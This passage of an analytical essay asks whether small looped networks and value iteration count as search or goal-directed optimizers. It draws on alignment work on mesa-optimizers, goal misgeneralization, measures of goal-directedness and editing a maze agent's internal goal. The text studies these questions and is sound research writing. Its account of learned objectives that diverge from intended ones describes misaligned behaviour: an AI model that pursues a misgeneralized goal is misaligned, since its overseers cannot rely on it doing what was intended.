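Two numbers are enough to show how this works. Let every on cell cost 1.5, apart from the fixed start and goal, and let every pair of side-by-side on cells save 1. Switching off a cell that has k on neighbours then changes the energy by

k − 1.5.

A dead end has k = 1, so switching it off lowers the energy by 0.5. A corridor cell has k = 2, so switching it off would raise the energy by 0.5, and it stays on.

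The earlier tree maze has 23 open cells, including the start and goal, and 22 neighbouring pairs. With every open cell on, its energy is 21 × 1.5 − 22 = 9.5. Each of the eight cells in the side branch lowers the energy by 0.5 as it switches off, and the search stops at 5.5 with only the route on.

This is not the lowest energy. A route of n cells between the fixed ends contains n + 1 neighbouring pairs, so its energy is

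1.5n − (n + 1) = 0.5n − 1.

If all n cells are off, the energy is 0, so the empty board has lower energy than the correct route whenever n is greater than 2. In the example, n is 13 and the route's energy is 5.5.

The search does not reach the empty board because every sequence of moves leading there first raises the energy. Switching off one cell in the middle of the route raises it from 5.5 to 6. If that change were forced, three moves would then lower the energy: switching the cell back on, or switching off either of its neighbours. Switching the cell back on repairs the route. Switching off a neighbour leaves a two-cell gap, which the rule cannot close, and the rest of the route then switches off cell by cell until the energy is 0.

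The learned energy has the same property. Hoover and colleagues report that the empty board had a lower energy than the solution on every maze they used for development, so a program that found the exact minimum would erase the route and return the wrong answer. Training allows this because it compares a solved maze only with boards that differ in one cell, never with the empty board. The starting state and the local rule together find the route.

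Sudoku is different, because breaking a rule raises the energy and a correct board has the lowest energy. Without being given the rules, CRAM learned to penalise equal digits in exactly the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box. Its search runs from four random boards at once, makes some random moves to escape false minima, and stops when a board's energy is as low as that of the training solutions. Median computation grew 22-fold from the easiest puzzles to the hardest. CRAM solved 99.996% of the test puzzles and never stopped at a wrong answer.

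### Comparison with the looped models

The differences in size and cost on Maze-Unique are extreme:

| Model | Solved | Learned numbers | Training time | Operations per maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 40.0% | 27 million | 7.1 hours | 3.0 × 10¹² |
| TRM | 92.2% | 6.8 million | 15.6 hours | 3.8 × 10¹² |
| Tiny Recursive Message Passing | 99.23% | 60,700 | 7.6 hours | 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| CRAM | 100% | 18 | 0.13 seconds | 8.4 × 10⁵ |

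CRAM's designers, however, chose a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, used the same costs everywhere, fixed the walls and endpoints, and started with every open cell on. HRM and TRM have to learn from 1,000 examples which of 900 cells are relevant to one another. CRAM is therefore better evidence about the test than about how best to build a general solver.

Hoover and colleagues show that, with weights set by hand, an energy with three distinct nonzero values solves all of Maze-Unique, and an energy with only one such value solves all of Sudoku-Extreme. They caution that a high score on these benchmarks shows only that a model has learned a few rules about pairs of cells, and does not predict success on harder tasks such as ARC-AGI.

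CRAM shows that filling dead ends is enough for a perfect score, but not that the looped models solve mazes this way. Models with attention could reach the same answers by other methods. One could test this by giving models trained on Maze-Unique mazes that contain loops and comparing their errors with those of dead-end filling, as Knutson and colleagues did for DT-Net.

### A distance-like field for mazes with loops

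Like plain dead-end filling, CRAM fails on the loops of Maze-Hard. To let it compare the two sides of a loop, Hoover and colleagues added a second number z to each open cell, which repeatedly changes to

z ← (sum of the open neighbours' z, plus 1 at the goal) / m.

The number m is learned and always greater than 4. A cell has at most four neighbours in this sum, so the update is a contraction. The final value of z adds up all walks from the goal to the cell, including those that double back, with a walk of L steps contributing 1/m^(L+1). Long walks contribute very little, so z falls with distance. If m is 5, each step along a long corridor multiplies z by about 0.21. However, z only resembles a distance, because a cell that many walks can reach gets a larger value than another cell at the same distance. Value iteration uses the best neighbour's value instead of adding up all the neighbours'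 values, so its values do not depend on the number of routes.

Once z has settled, CRAM starts again with every open cell on. Each cell is linked to the neighbour with the largest z, after an adjustment for direction, and the energy is lower when linked cells are both on. Following the links always leads to the goal, so they form a tree even if the maze has loops. The cells at the tips of the tree switch off first, then those further in, until only the path from the start to the goal remains. In effect, z turns a maze with loops into one that dead-end filling can solve.

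The extension adds 11 learned numbers: m, five that set the strength of the links, and five that set a preference among directions. The last five let the model learn which of many shortest paths the benchmark accepts. With 29 numbers in total and less than half a minute of training, the model solved 999 of the 1,000 test mazes in each of three runs.

All three runs failed on the same maze. A six-cell dead end runs along the border right beside the path, and the learned costs for nearby cells keep the dead end's cells on.

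The extension worked because its designers knew in advance that the missing quantity was distance from the goal. When they let the model learn which kind of cell should feed the field, instead of placing the input at the goal themselves, it solved none of the mazes used for development. Hoover and colleagues say that how to learn such hidden quantities without knowing the task's design is still an open problem.

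## Whether repeated Bellman updates count as search

Finding the shorter side of a loop requires some comparison between routes. Dead-end filling cannot make one but value iteration can, which gives it a better claim to be search. The claim rests on a short argument:

1. A procedure searches if it selects the best of many alternatives by a criterion.
2. After k sweeps, the value of each state is the return of the best k-step plan from that state.
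3. Therefore, k sweeps search the k-step plans.

The second statement is a theorem, but it describes only the result, and a procedure can return the best result without selecting anything. On an empty grid, the length of the shortest route is the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal, and computing that sum is not a search. To classify the sweeps as search, one must also show that they reach their result by selection.

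### Merging 48,620 routes

In an open 10 × 10 grid with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite one, a shortest route makes nine moves across and nine down, in any order, so there are 18!/(9! × 9!) = 48,620 shortest routes. If different moves carry different penalties, so that the routes' totals differ, a program that lists every route and totals it separately has to add up 875,160 penalties.

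Value iteration needs 18 sweeps of 100 cells, or 1,800 cell updates. If the goal starts at 0 and every other cell at infinity, as in Bellman–Ford, the number in the start cell after 18 sweeps is the lowest total among the 48,620 shortest routes, because no other plan of 18 moves or fewer reaches the goal. Each update uses the values of at most four neighbours, and the calculation takes fewer than 6,500 additions. On a 20 × 20 grid, the number of shortest routes rises to 35 billion, but the number of updates rises only to 15,200.

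The saving comes from merging plans that share a part. For example, there are 126 shortest ways to reach the cell five moves across and four down from the start, and 126 to continue from it to the goal, so 15,876 of the routes pass through it. The lowest-cost ending is the same for every beginning, so storing its cost in the cell rules out the other 125 endings for all 126 beginnings. The program thus eliminates 15,750 routes without computing the total cost of any of them.

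Each update is also a small selection among the possible moves. It adds each move's penalty to the value of the cell the move leads to, and takes the move with the lowest total. This selection is the process that the second premise leaves out.

Much of the classical literature supports this argument. Schmalz and Trevizan (2026) call value iteration "a blind-search algorithm" in *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. Bonet and Hansen write in *Heuristic Search for Planning under Uncertainty* that traditional dynamic programming can be viewed as blind, or uninformed, search. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* builds the table of costs by running a lowest-cost-first search backwards from the goal.

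### Scores without plans

Yet no cell contains a complete plan, and the procedure never compares two complete plans. Sutton (1990) counted this as an advantage of dynamic programming, which "need not consider the extremely large number of sequences possible" when outcomes are uncertain. On this reading, value iteration finds the best plan because it does not search through plans.

But a cell can compare two routes without storing either one, as long as it has a value for each. In the small maze used earlier to illustrate value iteration, the cell where the loop begins picks the shorter way round just by comparing its neighbours' values.

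Chess programs that look ahead similarly pass scores back through a tree of positions instead of writing out and comparing complete strategies. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), alignment researcher Abram Demski uses "selection" for optimization that tries out options and evaluates them, and puts these programs' recursive search for good moves in subgames "solidly" in that class. *Searching for Search* (Kees and janus, 2022) adds that a search process might work on smaller or relaxed subproblems and never refer directly to the full target.

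The comparison with chess is imperfect because a chess program generates each position by making a move, whereas value iteration starts with a complete list of states and constructs no route until an agent follows the finished values. Someone who thinks search must construct its candidates can therefore accept the point about merging routes and still deny that value iteration is search.

### From blind sweeps to focused search

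Searching also normally involves deciding where to look, whereas value iteration updates every state, including those that no sensible route would visit.

This is usually called blind search, which suggests that the sweeps do search, but badly. The history of the algorithms supports that view, because the standard focused methods keep the Bellman update and either restrict where they apply it or change the order.

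Sniedovich (2006), in *Dijkstra's algorithm revisited*, argues that Dijkstra's algorithm, which textbooks usually present as a greedy method, is a dynamic programming procedure "par excellence". The algorithm starts with a distance of 0 at the source and infinity elsewhere, and repeatedly picks the unprocessed node with the lowest provisional distance. It then lowers the distances of that node's neighbours wherever the route through it is shorter. According to Sniedovich, this best-first order distinguishes the algorithm from other ways of solving the Bellman equation.

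In the five-node graph from the discussion of Bellman–Ford, Dijkstra's algorithm processes S at cost 0, B at 1, A at 3, and then C and D at 4. It processes each node once, whereas Bellman–Ford updates all five nodes in every round. Processing each node only once requires that no edge has a negative length. It also requires finding the lowest provisional cost in the whole graph, which a local update rule can't do in one step. On a grid where all moves cost the same, a flood reaches nearer cells first, so it follows the same order without having to search for the lowest cost.

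A* directs its search toward the goal by picking the node with the lowest sum of the cost so far and a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost. If the estimate is admissible, meaning it never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* finds a lowest-cost route. Suppose the start and the goal are at opposite ends of the fifth row of the open 10 × 10 grid, all moves cost 1, and the heuristic is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. Every cell in that row has a sum of 9, and every other cell has a sum of at least 11. A* therefore processes only the nine cells leading to the goal, while Dijkstra's algorithm must first process the 65 cells that are closer to the start than the goal is.

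The benefit depends on the problem. With the start and goal in opposite corners, all 100 cells have a sum of 18, so the same heuristic excludes none of them. With a heuristic of zero everywhere, A* processes nodes in the same order as Dijkstra's algorithm, which is a breadth-first search when all step costs are equal.

Real-time dynamic programming works without a complete list of states. Barto, Bradtke and Singh introduced it in *Learning to act using real-time dynamic-programming* (1995), building on Richard Korf's earlier method for problems without chance. As Bonet and Hansen describe it, an agent begins at the start state, applies a Bellman update to its current state, takes the move that looks best, and repeats this until it reaches the goal, then begins another trial. States it has never visited keep their heuristic values.

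The updates also get the agent out of dead ends. Suppose cell A leads to a one-cell dead end, B, and to an exit estimated to be 3 moves from the goal. The estimates for A and B both start at 0.

| Agent at | Updated cost | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | To B |
| B | 2 | To A |
| A | 3 | To B |
| B | 4 | To A |
| A | 4 | To the exit |

Each visit makes the alley look worse, until leaving looks better than staying. A trial also traces one route from start to goal, so this method comes closer than value iteration to trying out whole plans.

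LAO* explores more systematically. It builds a graph outwards from the start, expands states at the edge of the best partial solution, and uses Bellman updates to carry the new estimates back. The resulting policy can contain cycles, which may be needed when a move can fail and leave the agent where it was. Röger and Keller's lecture slides, *Planning and Optimization* (2018), present A*, its extension AO* for branching plans, and LAO* as one family whose members differ in how they pass costs back.

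Even a focused method can waste effort re-evaluating moves that are not worth making. Schmalz and Trevizan give an example in which the heuristic assigns a cell below the start too high a cost for it to be worth expanding. Improved LAO*, a faster version of LAO*, never expands the cell but still re-evaluates the move into it whenever it updates the start. Their algorithm begins with no moves and adds one only when the current costs make it look promising. On many problems it considered only 40% of the moves that improved LAO* did, and on some as few as 1%. It was 2.8 times as fast on average.

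Every method in this series compares alternatives, including the plain sweep. The later methods add ways to skip parts of the problem. One can still reserve the word "search" for methods that do this, and Bonet and Hansen define *heuristic* search in roughly that way, as using an admissible heuristic and a given start state to prune parts of the problem. They define dynamic programming separately, as solving a recursion such as Bellman's equation and storing the results of subproblems for reuse. A* and real-time dynamic programming meet both definitions. Value iteration meets only the definition of dynamic programming, and IDA*, a relative of A* that stores no results, meets only that of heuristic search. Since a method can be both, showing that a network does one does not rule out that it also does the other.

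### Floods and strings

Water poured into a maze also spreads along every corridor and reaches the exit first by the shortest way, but nobody says the water is searching. Sniedovich describes a simpler device, which George Minty proposed in 1957. It is a string model of a road network, with a knot for each city and string lengths proportional to the lengths of the roads. Pulling the knots for Los Angeles and Boston apart tightens the strings along the shortest route between them.

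Moore's flood came from a similar setting. Claude Shannon had built a maze-solving machine, and a visitor asked why it did not always find the shortest path. Shannon found several methods suited to analogue devices, while Moore worked out the step-by-step algorithms. Computer scientists readily call Moore's flood a search, since it is the standard breadth-first search, but whether it belongs in the same class as a chess program is a separate question.

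The strings, like the formula for an empty grid, show that producing the shortest route is not enough to count as search. But they don't refute the version of the argument that relies on comparisons inside the procedure. A string goes tight because it is too short to stay slack, and nothing in the model evaluates another route, whereas a Bellman update does evaluate alternative routes. In the five-node graph, A first receives a cost of 4 from the direct road and later replaces it with 3, the cost through B. A flood that tagged each node once and moved along one edge per step would have kept the 4.

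This defence is weakest on the mazes that most of the networks solve. When all moves cost the same and every cell except the goal starts at infinity, the first finite value to reach a cell is the lowest it will ever have, so later comparisons never change it. Bellman updates on such a maze behave just like a flood, and the case for calling them search has to rely on what they would do if some moves cost more than others.

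### Dead-end filling as a test case

Dead-end filling uses no values, takes no maximum or minimum, and has no preference for shorter routes. It deletes cells that no route to the goal needs, without comparing routes. The rule treats the start and the goal identically, only exempting both from deletion, so it does not represent which one the route is supposed to reach.

Dead-end filling and value iteration behave differently in a tree maze with two goals. If both goals are exempt from deletion, dead-end filling leaves a branching set of corridors that connects the start to both. Value iteration, given equal rewards at the goals and a penalty for every move, leads to the nearer goal. It leads to the farther one if that goal's reward is sufficiently larger. Dead-end filling can adapt when a goal moves, but it cannot represent that one goal is better than another or that moving through a corridor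 carries a larger penalty.

Kees and janus suggest looking for this kind of flexibility, arguing that a general-purpose search has to take its target as a replaceable input instead of having it built into the procedure. Value iteration takes any map of rewards, while dead-end filling takes only the positions of its endpoints.

However, a program can also make the same deletions by comparing scores. CRAM, the 18-number model of Hoover and colleagues, does this when it switches off dead ends to lower its energy, and computer scientists call this local search. A program that counts open neighbours would delete the same cells without scoring anything.

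Whether filling dead ends counts as search therefore depends on how the system selects which cells to fill. Even CRAM does not search for routes in any straightforward sense, because the correct route often does not have the lowest energy. For DT-Net, the evidence concerns which corridors disappear and in what order. No one has found an energy function inside the network, or any other score it uses to compare possible answers.

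### Positions among alignment researchers

Alignment researchers have argued at length about what counts as search, but mostly using examples other than value iteration. Much of the debate started with Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, which requires internal search.

Demski thinks this definition covers selection but not what he calls control. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on it and try again, and only its final output matters. A controller, such as a thermostat, gets one run in the world and has to act well throughout. Demski suspects that guided missiles plan by explicit formulae, and says that if so, they do not perform selection. They would then lack a "goal" in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, even though they use a model of the world to work out how to reach an explicit objective.

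Value iteration has features of both selection and control. While the sweeps are running, they resemble the recursive game-tree search that Demski accepts as selection. Once the values are finished, an agent that just moves to the best neighbour is closer to a thermostat. Barto, Bradtke and Singh mention a related view, that dynamic programming can compile the results of planning into reactive strategies. The network of Han and colleagues contains only the compiled result, because it learned its scores for one fixed map during training, and any search would have happened then.

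John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) gives a broader definition, in which general-purpose search is a process that takes in a problem or goal from a wide range and returns a plan that solves it or scores well. Wentworth has also listed memoization, the storing of results from smaller searches, among the tricks that make such a process efficient. This nearly answers whether Bellman updates count, because storing the results of subproblems is the central idea of dynamic programming. The definition is weak, however, because it places almost no limits on the process. It could include Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves any solvable system of linear equations by calculation, without evaluating candidate solutions.

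Kees and janus say that most people would count A* and Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out moves partly at random, as search, but that people disagree about evolution and gradient descent. At the most general level, they describe search as narrowing a large space of candidates to a single solution that meets some criteria. Value iteration fits this description, but so does dead-end filling on a tree maze, which starts with every open cell and ends with the one route. They recognize that the description risks being too inclusive, since an image classifier also narrows many possible inputs to one answer without doing what people worry about.

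Rubi Hudson, the least optimistic of these writers, concludes in *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) that looking for search inside networks is "conceptually fraught", perhaps too much so to be worth pursuing.

### Definitions that give a yes or a no

Most of the disagreement is about whether a procedure counts as considering a plan if it handles only a score that represents many plans.

| What search requires | Repeated Bellman updates | Dead-end filling |
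|---|---|---|
| Comparing alternatives by a score, which may stand for many plans | Yes | No, unless a score decides the deletions |
| Constructing complete plans and evaluating each one | No | No |
| Using a heuristic and a given start to leave out states (Bonet and Hansen's heuristic search) | No, until something focuses the updates | No |
| Returning a good plan for any of a wide range of goals (Wentworth) | Yes, if the states can be listed | No |
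| Shrinking a space of candidates to one solution (Kees and janus) | Yes | Yes, on tree mazes |

It is harder to tell whether Bellman updates count as search under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. In value iteration, the reward map is an explicit objective, and the definition allows a search space made up of policies, which the finished values provide. The system must also search through that space, but the definition does not specify whether a search has to examine its candidates one by one. Bellman updates fail this condition if it does, and meet it if ruling out 15,750 routes with one stored number counts as searching through them.

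## Goal-directed, or only apparently so

Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to perform search and to contain an explicit objective that guides it. Other writers drop both requirements and judge a system by where it ends up, or by how well a supposed goal predicts its behaviour. These standards often give different results for the small networks, where researchers know a good deal about what happens inside.

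### Three standards

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective, which a system uses in its own search, from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from its actions. Every system arguably has a behavioural objective, since even a bottle cap achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Finding an objective that fits a system's behaviour is therefore little evidence, by itself, that the system has a mesa-objective.

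Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system needs neither an internal objective nor a search. A program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent qualifies, because it still converges if someone overwrites its current estimate. So do a growing tree and a ball rolling into a valley, although neither is an agent. Bouncing billiard balls do not qualify, because moving one ball changes where they come to rest. Flint allows the target set to be a cycle, so DT-Net's alternation between two states does not disqualify it.

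Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a numerical measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*.

### Scoring a mouse

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Let the utility be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The method predicts the mouse's moves with a family of models, in which the probability of an action is proportional to

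exp(β × expected utility of the action).

When β is 0, the model chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the better action more reliably. The score is the best average, over all values of β, of

log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1 / number of actions).

The best fit for this mouse is β = log 2, which predicts that it goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the cheese's location predicts their moves equally well. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

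Scores add up over successive decisions, so scores from tasks of different sizes are not directly comparable. For example, suppose an agent has four possible moves at each step and gets a reward only if it reaches the goal in exactly four steps, by the only route that short. If it always does so, it scores 4 × log 4, or about 5.5.

The score also depends on whether the utility can refer to the system's own outputs. If it can, every deterministic system gets the maximum, as the bottle cap did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces. The same problem affects the prefix-sum and maze networks, whose only behavior is to give an answer. One can ask Dennett's question about them only informally, by checking whether attributing a goal to them predicts their answers to new problems better than describing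 their rule does.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective. If a black hole will swallow a mouse whichever way the mouse moves, random behaviour is as good as optimal behaviour, and whether the mouse counts as seeking the black hole depends on how the model is set up. Goals also have endless, slightly different variants, such as eating this cheese, eating any cheese, or eating cheese now. They conclude that a score only describes how well a formal model fits a system.

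That is a good reason to distrust a single absolute score, but researchers can still compare two specific descriptions. For example, "mark the route" and "mark everything except dead ends" predict the same answers on tree mazes but different answers on mazes with loops, so researchers can use mazes with loops to check which prediction is right.

### Five cases

| System | Explicit objective and search | Reaches its target despite disturbance | Goal helps to predict behaviour |
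|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-sum sweep | No: it compares no alternatives | Yes: it overwrites wrong values from left to right | No: "give the parity" adds nothing to the rule |
| DT-Net | Unproven: nobody has found a score inside it | Yes, on ordinary mazes: it recovers when its state is erased | Only partly: "mark the route" fails on loops |
| Value iteration | Explicit objective, but whether it searches is disputed | Yes, with a discount below 1: all starting values converge | Yes: the rewards predict an agent's moves |
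| Sokoban agent | Partly: routes compete, but their strength omits the penalty for moves | Within limits: it replans, but cannot free a box from a corner | Mostly: it finishes nearly all ordinary levels |
| CRAM on mazes | Yes: it lowers an explicit energy | Hardly: one erased cell can lead to an empty board | Not if the goal is low energy, which predicts an empty board |

The sweep and CRAM get opposite results on the first two standards. A sweep along a 512-bit string reaches the same final answer from any of 2⁵¹² starting states, so its basin is very broad.

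Yet a parity sweep has no goal in any ordinary sense. It does not represent one outcome as better than another, and it cannot choose how to reach the answer. Recovery from a disturbance is therefore not good evidence of a goal. This is consistent with Flint's view, since he expects many optimizing systems not to be agents.

CRAM has an explicit objective, its energy, but minimizing that energy more effectively would ruin its answers. As Hoover and colleagues note, exact solvers such as toulbar2 cannot find the correct route from it. One could say either that CRAM has the wrong objective and its weak search hides the problem, or that the energy is just a part of the dead-end-filling procedure. The distinction matters much less on Sudoku, where correct boards have the lowest energy.

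### An optimizer with very few goals

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, whose study of the maze network led to FAR.AI's work on Sokoban, considers the network technically a learned optimizer because it can connect any two endpoints, but thinks its range of goals is too limited for it to be very useful for studying more capable ones.

The endpoints work as a target that can be changed. A 9 × 9 maze has 25 points, which gives 300 possible pairs of endpoints, and the same weights can handle many of them. When Bansal and colleagues moved the goal during a run, the network corrected the route.

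However, a system is not an optimizer just because its answer changes with the input. The prefix-sum sweep also gives the right answer for any string, and changing one bit changes its target. Garriga-Alonso's conclusion is reasonable by Flint's standard, because the network recovers from disturbances and a small change to the maze redirects it. But the conclusion goes beyond the evidence under the standard of Hubinger and colleagues, since dead-end filling needs no score and nobody has found one in DT-Net.

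### The wrong goal or the wrong method

Knutson and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may explain the loops in DT-Net's answers. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts goal misgeneralization with capability misgeneralization, in which a system is simply incompetent on new problems.

*CoinRun* (2023) defines goal misgeneralization more formally. The system behaves as a maximizer of some reward R′ in both the training and test environments, but a maximizer of the intended reward R would behave the same way only in training.

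Dead-end filling fits this definition well. On any maze, it leaves the largest set of open cells in which every cell, apart from the start and the goal, has at least two neighbours in the set. The rule never removes a cell from such a set, because every cell in it has enough open neighbours, and it stops only when the remaining cells form such a set. This set is the route on a tree maze, but it includes the loops if the maze has any. A reward R′ for marking exactly this set therefore predicts DT-Net's answers on both kinds of maze, provided the start is at a dead end.

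But this R′ only restates the result of the method as a reward, which one can do for any deterministic procedure. It also fails to predict behaviour on tree mazes with open starts, where R and R′ both reward the correct route but DT-Net often fails to mark it. Masks missing large pieces of the route achieve neither goal, so these look like failures of capability. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals may be the ones that keep predicting behaviour when conditions change. R′ does not meet this criterion.

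*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests whether a system's behaviour is better explained by treating it as a goal-directed agent or as a device. In a grid world, the agent model better explained a policy that walked to the wrong place after the goal had moved, while the device model better explained one that got stuck when the start moved. DT-Net's errors on loops are harder to classify, because a simple mechanical rule predicts them as well as a reward does.

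To tell the two readings apart, researchers could train a probe to predict from DT-Net's state which side of a loop is shorter, then edit that information to check whether the network uses it. If DT-Net computes the shorter side and still marks both, it has the ability to find the shortest route but applies it to something else. If it never computes the shorter side, the method has failed and there is no need to suppose that the network had a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that an agent's consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

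Further training could also help show whether DT-Net can compare routes. If it already can, training on a few mazes with short loops might be enough to make it do so, and it should then handle long loops too. If it cannot, it would have to learn how, and might learn to handle only short loops. The networks that Knutson and colleagues trained on mazes with loops were less able to solve larger mazes. This is only weak evidence that DT-Net cannot compare routes, because those networks started from random weights.

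For now, "the method failed" is the better description of DT-Net's errors. It explains the loops without assuming that the network has a goal, and the failures on open starts don't support the view that it has one.

The difference matters when choosing a remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* observes that improving a planner's predictions would probably reduce capability failures but could worsen goal misgeneralization by helping the system pursue the wrong goal. In a maze, a reliable distance signal would help a network that lacked only a way to compare routes, but not one whose goal was to keep every loop.

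### Retargeting as a test

If a system contains a goal, it should be possible to change that goal internally without impairing the system's competence. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried this on an agent trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere after training, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

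About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels were found to track the cheese. Replacing their contents with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the agent's most likely move at a key junction in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Setting just one number out of 32,768 to a high value often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze.

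Editing the channels that track the cheese gave only partial control over where the agent went. Mini and colleagues scored each target square by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading directly to it. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. For a path of ten moves, these scores give the agent a 1.3% or 2.6% chance of making every move correctly, although it could still arrive by a detour. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track it.

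This agent's network is feed-forward, with 15 convolutional layers and no repeated block, so a network can have a partly editable goal without iteration. Such a goal does not require search either. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict whether the agent would go there, even after Mini and colleagues controlled for walking distance. Straight-line distance should not affect a procedure that compares the lengths of complete routes.

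A successful edit does not prove that a system has a goal. When Zhou and colleagues copied part of a looped transformer's state from one string to another, the model's later answers matched the copied state, but that state only recorded a step in a calculation. A better test is whether the edited system reaches the same new target from different starting points by using different moves.

Value iteration passes this stricter test because, given a new reward map, the same updates lead an agent to the new goal from any cell that can reach it. The evidence for the Sokoban agent is weaker. Most successful edits changed how a box would reach a target, while edits meant to change which target the agent would fill next rarely worked. One could move a target in the channels that mark targets and check whether the agent plans sensible pushes to the new square.

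For DT-Net, researchers could copy the internal marks of the goal to another dead end and remove the originals. They would have to repeat the edit at every iteration, because recall keeps restoring the real goal. If this worked, it would show only that the endpoint can be moved. To support the goal misgeneralization reading, an edit would have to make the network keep only the shorter side of each loop, instead of the whole loop, in mazes of many sizes.

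### From small networks to larger models

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that measures built around one agent in a fixed environment become intractable when agents influence one another, and they doubt that precise definitions of goals will extend beyond toy examples. Even the link between search and goals is uncertain. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but a footnote in their paper acknowledges that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

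Arghal and colleagues are more optimistic about applying the methods to larger models. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, on grids of up to 15 × 15 cells. Swapping the start and the goal did not significantly change its performance. But when they added a key that served no purpose, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Probes of the model's internal state recovered a rough map of the grid and plans several moves long, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with them. They conclude that researchers need to examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour.

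Small networks are most useful for testing such methods. A parity sweep recovers from a disturbance without having a goal, so recovery alone doesn't prove that a model of any size has one. The Sokoban agent shows that training on rewards alone can produce internal plans. Neither case shows how often large models contain goals, or what those goals would be.
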